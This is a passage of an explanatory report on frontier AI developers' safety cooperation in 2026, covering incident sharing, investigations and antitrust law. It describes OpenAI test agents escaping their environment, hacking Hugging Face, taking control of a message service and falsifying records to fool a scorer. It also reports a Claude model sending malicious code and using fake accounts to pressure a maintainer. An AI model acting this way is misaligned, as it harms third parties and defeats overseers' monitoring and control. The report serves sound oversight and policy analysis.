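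Balesni worked on such an agreement at OpenAI until his dismissal. According to the October letter by Korbak and colleagues, the work included limits on developing designs that nobody can monitor. Korbak had meanwhile been investigating why the reasoning of Astra and related models had become harder to monitor. The letter urges OpenAI and other developers not to make any further changes that reduce monitorability while they depend on it for safety, a considerably stricter position than the 2025 paper's.

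No final agreement seems to have followed. The companies would first have had to settle difficult questions, such as how much reasoning a model may do silently and who would check compliance. A company can test a rival's public model, but it cannot see the design of the model the rival is training next. To show that it was complying, each developer would have to reveal details of its unreleased models, most obviously to an independent evaluator that all of them trust.

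### The talks disclosed in September 2026

OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters on 15 September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. "It's better to try to work together to prioritize safety," he said, according to *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Claims Journal. Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment.

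The disclosure came three days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced models, but the talks had started before then. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that they grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on this idea, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

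The main subject was therefore common rules, including tests that a model would have to pass before release. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) notes that a shared body could let competitors coordinate so that none has to slow down alone, a difficulty the researchers also faced over readable reasoning. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight.

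All three companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they could in principle have used it for this purpose. However, the Forum was set up to exchange information and develop good practice, and its published rules give it no power to stop a member's release. A smaller group may also agree more quickly. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, along with every developer outside the Forum, might have to follow standards that their three strongest competitors wrote.

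Smaller developers made this objection immediately. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Cohere competes with all three companies, so both he and they have an interest in the outcome. Amodei had asked the government to help the companies cooperate without breaking competition law, while Lehane said OpenAI did not think it needed an exemption.

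The three companies have not said whether they also exchanged test results or incident details in these meetings. OpenAI had an incident to discuss, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July. A warning about exactly how the agents got out might have been more useful to Anthropic and Google than a draft standard.

### What companies share and what they hold back

Companies are most willing to share information about attacks by outsiders. The Forum's first exchanges, before the 2025 agreement, covered Anthropic's published jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum to share methods of detecting Chinese companies that copy their models by training on the models' answers, according to the commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, which cites Bloomberg.

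A company loses little by sharing this kind of information, because the attacker is to blame. The attacker will probably try the same method on a competitor next, so a company that shares a warning can expect a useful one in return. Copying also hurts all three companies commercially. Their cooperation against it shows that rivals can organise quickly against a shared outside threat, but it is weak evidence that they would be equally open about a danger one of them had created.

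OpenAI was much slower to share news of its own failures. Koch and his co-authors point out that it disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face had announced it. They add that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian Medicare site, a German-language wiki and US government websites, and that the company kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "not been as fast as we would have liked". OpenAI may have told other developers privately before telling the public, but neither it nor the Forum has said so.

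The agreement's third category covers a model's ability to act on its own, so OpenAI could have warned the other members as soon as it understood what its agents had done. Other developers were running similar tests and might then have checked their own test environments. But the incentives discourage such warnings. A company that admits a failure gives competitors something to use against it and may prompt a lawsuit or an investigation. Explaining the cause can also mean revealing how it trains and tests its models. Its rivals get most of the benefit, because they can fix the same fault without the embarrassment.

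In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing declines quickly if participants fear penalties, legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage. It proposes keeping voluntary sharing separate from the incident reports that laws such as California's SB 53 require. It wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly and leave near-misses and early warnings to voluntary channels. It also argues that telling other members about a problem should not by itself create a duty to tell a regulator.

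There is a reasonable case for this. An engineer is more likely to admit a near-miss to peers who can help than to an official who can fine the company, and a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But six companies could all know about a serious weakness while the government and the public did not. The narrow definition the Forum recommends would also benefit its own members, who would otherwise have to file the reports.

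Companies sometimes publish unflattering findings. Anthropic reported that a rival's model had behaved better than its own, and OpenAI published evidence that Astra was harder to monitor. In both cases the fault appeared in a planned test, the company chose when to announce it, and nobody had been harmed. Incidents outside a test are different because they may involve a victim who wants compensation and a regulator who wants to know which manager approved the work. An employee who knows about such an incident may be the only person willing to report it. But sending the details to a rival's safety team would probably break a confidentiality agreement, and none of the American whistleblower laws or bills covers a report to a competitor.

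## Who investigates when an AI model causes an incident?

When an AI model causes an incident, its developer usually leads the investigation, because the developer holds the records of what the model did. Outsiders see those records only if the developer agrees or a legal order forces it to share them. No American agency investigates AI incidents the way crash investigators examine air accidents. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best-documented case so far, because the victim, the model's developer and a team of invited researchers each published a report.

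### How the breach came to light

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment and switched off some safeguards so that the models would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, some agents, which are copies of a model working through tasks on their own, got out of the closed environment and onto the internet on 8 July. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, might hold material about their tasks. They broke in between 11 and 13 July, using credentials left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

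Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Two days later, an alarm alerted OpenAI to agents attacking its internal systems. Its staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that roughly ten days passed between the intrusion and OpenAI's confirmation to Hugging Face.

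OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. In late May one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the service they were using to exchange messages. OpenAI took that service offline and fixed some of the weaknesses. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again a day later.

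### What OpenAI's report covered

OpenAI's 37-page report sets out a timeline, the models involved, the other companies affected and the changes OpenAI planned to make. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings. OpenAI says it hired CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement that can help a company keep the experts' work confidential in a lawsuit.

The report covers the agents in much more detail than the managers. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and says that leaders responsible for incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so the report does not establish why the June run continued or who approved the July restart. *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post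 on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, complains of a lack of self-reflection about decision-making and safety culture, and finds the outside researchers' report far more revealing.

### How METR and Redwood Research became involved

OpenAI brought in METR just after METR had published a proposal for independent investigations, and the two agreed terms on 29 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes those terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research. Their technical contact was Korbak, whom OpenAI later dismissed.

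OpenAI gave the investigators some of the access in METR's proposal but withheld the parts most useful for finding a cause:

| METR's proposal | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' reasoning unredacted |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
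| Searches of the training data | None; the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on OpenAI's premises |

The parties agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI added a question about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation formally covered events from 26 June, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI limited the investigation to a narrower period, 7 to 13 July.

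METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. It also suggested changes to emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some of them. The investigators could describe their terms of access and flag important redactions. They did not see OpenAI's own report in advance, so their work does not confirm its claims.

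### What the investigators found and what they could not see

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Until then the public had heard of only one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended because of mistakes in the test. They divided up the work of finding a way to cheat, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments.

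The investigators also corrected early accounts of the attack, including OpenAI's, which suggested that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already work out the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Some therefore learned to falsify those records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale falsifications. A developer that relies on such records to monitor its models would want to know about the falsifications, even if the records of one test were unimportant.

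The investigation did not cover several larger questions. The investigators could not examine the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued until 19 July, or the message boards that agents had used during training since May. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs. They also could not test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI had cut off access to the main research model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been sensible containment, but it prevented the most direct experiment, which was to put the model in a similar situation and see what it did.

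Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. Instances of the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and in one case failed to say clearly that an agent's conduct was malicious. They noticed no deliberate lies from the model but could not rule them out. A second model from another developer could have provided a check, as a participant in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* suggested.

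OpenAI improved the terms during the investigation. It had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. After the investigators used their drafts to point out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided records covering over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The agents' conduct that week is therefore fairly well established, but the company's conduct before and after is much less clear.

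### Incidents that came out later

Other developers soon found similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 past runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had reached the real systems of three organisations, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error had left a route to the internet open in an environment run by another company. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after concluding that the systems were probably real. In September Anthropic asked METR to investigate.

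Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Anthropic's review shows that an incident can go unnoticed in a company's logs until someone searches them. The company deserves credit for looking, but nobody outside could check whether it had found everything. A developer that never searched would have had nothing to announce and would have looked safer. A May report by METR had already collected 44 incidents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover them up. The number of publicly known incidents therefore depends as much on who searched as on whose models misbehave.

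### The UK institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had an incident during its own test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which it ran with internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

AISI and Anthropic then each analysed the behaviour. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI replayed the scenario under different conditions. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect their awareness of the test. Anthropic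 published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

The institute had run the test, so it did not need Anthropic's permission to see what had happened. It could also replay the scenario, whereas METR could not run the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic knew how it had trained the model, so it and the institute could challenge mistakes in each other's accounts.

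However, both the institute and Anthropic had a stake in the findings. The institute had designed a test in which a model could reach real people, so it might have preferred to focus on the model's faults, while Anthropic might have preferred to blame the test. Anthropic's harsh description of its own model makes its analysis more credible, but a separate investigator would have been better placed to judge the institute's precautions.

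### Who must report an incident, and to whom?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office reviews the reports and can pass them to other parts of government, but SB 53 does not give it power to inspect a company or question its staff. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to report, and can use general investigative powers, as with the subpoena to OpenAI in the autumn.

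It is unclear whether California law required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Nobody died or was injured, so the closest category is the one for models that deceive their developer to get around controls. The agents did falsify records, but mainly to fool an automated scorer. OpenAI could also argue that the behaviour arose in a hacking test and did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition of a reportable incident was written for disasters and clear signs of one, and a break-in at another company can be neither.

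From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter deadline of 72 hours. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers but has less experience with AI. Illinois will also start requiring reports to its emergency management agency in January. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). These audits could reveal incidents that developers missed or decided not to report.

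The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Office can then demand documents and examine the model to check the company's account, which California's emergency office cannot do.

All these duties depend on the developer recognising what has happened. The 15-day period under SB 53 starts when a company discovers an incident, and OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face incident until 20 July. A deadline also does not stop an employee who sees the first signs from letting the test continue, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

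### Regulators and legislators step in

By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) notes that some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission, which has the best powers of any regulator, could not use them on the incidents that prompted its questions.

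In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC can compel answers that METR could only request, but its authority here concerns unfair or deceptive practices, such as misleading customers about safeguards. An agency building a legal case may never need to explain why hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack, which is mostly a scientific question.

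Congress began its own inquiries. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt models, and a separate bill for security audits by accredited auditors (Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026)). In an open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Public Citizen called for a congressional investigation and binding standards. By August, lawmakers were demanding that the companies' chief executives testify, according to the OECD's *AI Models Cause Security Breaches, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* also reports a Senate inquiry.

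Legislators still relied on the invited investigators for much of their technical evidence. METR's president, Chris Painter, briefed a Senate subcommittee on the Hugging Face breach and similar cases (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The limits OpenAI had set on METR's work therefore also limited what METR could tell the Senate.

### How aviation does it

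After a civil air accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the investigation. It is an independent federal agency, separate from the regulator that certifies aircraft, and it can subpoena records and witnesses. It decides what to examine and publishes its findings on the probable cause.

The airline and the manufacturer usually take part in an NTSB investigation as "parties", because the NTSB needs people who understand the aircraft. They send technical staff but may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and they may not release information from the investigation without permission. The NTSB can remove a party that breaks its rules. Parties can propose conclusions, but the NTSB writes the report.

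In the Hugging Face investigation, these roles were almost reversed. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions and controlled what became public, and the independent researchers took part on its terms. Under an aviation-style system, OpenAI's engineers would still have explained their logs, but the investigators could have followed the evidence back to the warnings in May and June and ordered OpenAI to preserve the research model for testing.

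The system also gives companies a reason to be frank. American law bars NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although the underlying facts can still come out in court. The NTSB cannot punish anyone or order a repair. It makes recommendations, and a regulator or company decides whether to follow them. A similar board for AI could therefore work alongside the FTC or a state attorney general.

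A plane crash is hard to hide, but an AI agent can break into a system and leave without the system's owner noticing. An AI investigation board would therefore still depend on reporting duties, monitoring and employees to learn what it should investigate. It would also need staff who can analyse frontier models, and most of those people work for developers or for the few organisations that evaluate these models.

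### Can an invited evaluator be independent?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic could revoke. The essay was a response to Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal powers that a bank cannot cancel. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit.

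METR's statements support part of the objection. Wijk and colleagues say they knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which gathered the 44 incidents, gave companies a "silent exit option", partly because METR needed to keep good relations with them. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anyone or was providing meaningful oversight.

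Reviewers invited in by AI companies have still published critical findings. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026).

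METR kept its access to Anthropic after criticizing the company. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. The terms of publication seem to have improved too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic removed nothing and they changed no conclusions. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered.

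These examples show that evaluators can criticise the companies that invite them, but they include only published reviews. The public might not learn that a company had vetoed a review, or that a developer had never requested an investigation. Most of the criticism concerned a company's arguments and precautions. A report blaming named executives for an incident with real victims would be harder for a company to tolerate, because it could lead to lawsuits. Even published findings do not oblige a company to act, and they can come late. METR's doubts about Anthropic's threshold appeared nearly four months after the date of the models it assessed.

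In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes that investigators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can spot a weak or overly friendly investigation. This partial remedy does not depend on trusting the evaluator. The Hugging Face report partly did this by explaining its methods and the gaps in its data. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, used its findings in a Guardian article about the agents' attempts to hide their cheating, as Common Dreams reports. But outsiders can reinterpret only the evidence they receive. Cotra and her colleagues' private report to OpenAI included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the public received no more than 30.

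## Does competition law let rivals cooperate on safety?

In the United States, AI developers can usually share warnings and test each other's models lawfully, as long as they do not use the contact to limit competition. An agreement to delay training or release is legally much riskier. Competition (antitrust) law treats a deal between rivals to supply less as one of the most serious violations, and no court has decided whether the dangers of AI could excuse one.

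### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that delays a model on its own initiative does not break it. But an agreement can be unwritten or public, and a court can infer one from what the rivals said and did.

Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), without considering why the companies made them. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that such agreements are very likely to be anticompetitive.

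The choice between the two rules often decides the case. The rule of reason requires the plaintiff to prove harm to competition first, and most plaintiffs fail. Under the per se rule, the plaintiff mainly has to prove that the agreement existed. Customers who win can collect three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes.

### Sharing warnings and testing each other's models

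Sharing a vulnerability carries the least risk, because neither company promises to compete less. The risk comes from whatever else their staff discuss. If an Anthropic engineer mentions to Google that the next Claude model will be two months late, Google learns that it need not hurry.

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging information about cyber threats for defensive purposes. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks the act might also cover some research that AI developers share, but would prefer Congress to say so expressly. The act lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it the next month for only a short period, so a company would need to check that it was still in force.

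Testing a rival's public model is nearly as safe, because any customer could run similar tests. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their 2025 cross-evaluation to public models for fear of regulators, but their wish to protect commercial secrets explains the limit at least as well. An independent evaluator could test unreleased models and share only the safety findings, so neither company would learn the other's plans.

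### Agreeing on a standard

Courts normally apply the rule of reason to common standards too, because standards can help customers compare products. A list of tests that every AI model should pass before release could help customers compare models.

Companies risk antitrust liability when they use a standard to exclude a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with people who would vote against allowing plastic conduit in a widely used electrical code. They said plastic was a fire hazard. A plastic manufacturer sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court, in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head*, upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies. The safety argument did not excuse how they had controlled the vote. A standard for AI could raise the same problem if the largest developers wrote it and required tests that only they could afford.

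A standard can also be too weak. If developers agreed not to exceed it, they would no longer compete to make the safest model. A minimum that each company is free to exceed is much easier to defend.

### Agreeing to wait

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train a larger model until all three could reliably monitor its reasoning, they would be competitors agreeing not to develop or sell a product. Felstead thinks a court might therefore condemn the agreement per se.

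The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still halts another company's work. A direct agreement to pause carries the greatest risk.

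For a pause to work, developers would want written triggers, inspections and penalties for cheating so that they could trust each other. Unfortunately, these would also be the best evidence against the companies, because a plaintiff could present them to a court as proof of an agreement.

A court still might not use the per se rule. Judges normally reserve it for practices they know well, and they have never ruled on a safety pause. A short pause after a specific failed test would look different from a promise to release fewer models each year. But a company's lawyers have to consider the consequences of losing, and even a case the company won could last for years.

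### Why "it was for safety" is a weak defence

Companies facing the rule of reason could at least explain why they had paused, but their explanation might carry little weight under the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*.

The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and dangerous structures. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not need to decide whether low bids made buildings less safe, because Congress had chosen competition. Engineers who thought competition too dangerous for their profession had to ask Congress for an exception.

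A developer that defended a pause by saying the AI race endangers the public would be making much the same argument. Even strong evidence of the danger might not help, because the Court rejected this kind of argument, not just the evidence for it.

Felstead suggests that a court might distinguish the two cases and be more lenient towards a monitored pause, because AI could cause a catastrophe and most of the victims would have had no dealings with the company. The scale of the danger is a real difference. The point about victims is less persuasive, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

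The ruling leaves more room for cooperation that improves competition. Companies could defend a shared test by showing that it gives buyers reliable safety information, which lets them choose the better product. That argument is hard to make for an agreement that gives buyers no new product to choose.

### The carmakers' case of 1969

Joint safety work can also slow safety improvements. In the 1950s, as smog worsened in Los Angeles, the main American carmakers began researching pollution controls together through their trade association. They agreed to share their patents royalty-free.

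In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that since 1953 they had conspired not to compete in developing or installing pollution-control equipment. According to the complaint, they had agreed to introduce devices only on dates acceptable to all of them. They allegedly held back one device across most of the country for a year, though at least some of the companies were willing to install it sooner. The department also alleged that in 1964 they told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, when they could have done so for the 1966 models.

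California also had information from independent manufacturers. That June it approved four of their exhaust devices, which meant the law would require controls on the 1966 models. The carmakers then met the earlier date with their own systems.

The companies settled later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred them from agreeing to hold back pollution controls and required them to license their patents without royalties.

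If the allegations were true, sharing patents gave the companies less reason to invent, because none could get ahead by finding a better device or fall behind by failing to find one. AI developers who share safety research could likewise have less reason to do it. The danger is greatest if they also agree on when to adopt an expensive safeguard, or jointly tell a regulator that it is not yet feasible. The regulator would then need an outside expert or an employee to contradict them.

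An employee who exposed such a deal today might have better protection than one who exposed a dangerous model. The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act of 2020 protects employees and contractors who report criminal antitrust violations to the federal government or to a supervisor. It does not cover violations of civil law alone, so the employee would need reason to think the deal was a crime.

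### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (which now runs xAI's chatbot Grok) over an alleged agreement to slow down. They filed the case in the federal court for the Northern District of California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini.

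The complaint centres on public statements made on 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis each responded in agreement. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the claim as one of "publicly agreeing" to slow down together. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

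The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This limit is sensible because courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

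The companies had not commented by 19 September, and none seems to have published a defence since. The court does not seem to have ruled by early December. The companies' most obvious defence is that four executives expressed an opinion and promised each other nothing. The plaintiffs will need facts suggesting a shared commitment, and public praise for an essay is weak evidence of one. The private talks that OpenAI disclosed on 15 September could help the plaintiffs if the companies discussed pace as well as standards.

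The plaintiffs must also show that a slowdown happened and harmed them. OpenAI paused training later in September, but Fortune linked the pause to the escape of OpenAI's agents from another test environment. A company may pause because its own safeguards failed, without any agreement with a rival. Valuing the features that a subscriber might otherwise have received would be even harder.

Speaking in public does not remove the legal risk, though. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to invite a competitor to end a price war. The FTC can act against such an invitation even if nobody accepts it. Amodei's essay had a very different purpose, but the Valassis case shows why a lawyer might worry about an executive who offers to slow down if competitors do.

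If the lawsuit over subscription prices survives the companies' early motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages about the talks. Those messages might show more about how the companies cooperate on safety than the companies have published, although a judge could keep many of them confidential.

### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his essay and asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" discussions between developers. He wrote that officials would not have to take part, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

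Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, pointed to airlines, which cooperate on safety. The comparison supports exchanging information about incidents but not a joint slowdown, because airlines that agreed to fly fewer planes would break the law. OpenAI has a reason to sound confident, since asking for an exemption might suggest that its existing talks needed one.

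*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main American business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether agreements to slow the rollout of AI needed special protection. Most sided with OpenAI in opposing a formal exemption, but thought that guidance from the agencies would be useful. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another thought that the 1978 engineers' ruling might prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. At least one panellist would accept an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without one would lead to a "slippery slope". The Chamber does not name the panellists or say how many answered, so the results are a better guide to the range of expert views than to how widely each is held.

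Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a narrower exemption, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. According to Claims Journal, the bill would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* that legislation of this kind would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security work.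 But information sharing is already the form of cooperation that carries the least antitrust risk, so an exemption limited to it would reassure cautious lawyers but would not make an agreement between developers to pause lawful.

Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill. Senators Grassley and Coons also tried to add their whistleblower protections to that bill. Congress could pass the exemption without the protections, which would make it easier for developers to discuss a danger privately but would not protect an employee who reports the same danger to a regulator.

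### What officials have said

American antitrust agencies have given companies little encouragement to cooperate. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted the country to be "a giant in the AI space" without companies breaking the rules on information sharing and collaboration (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

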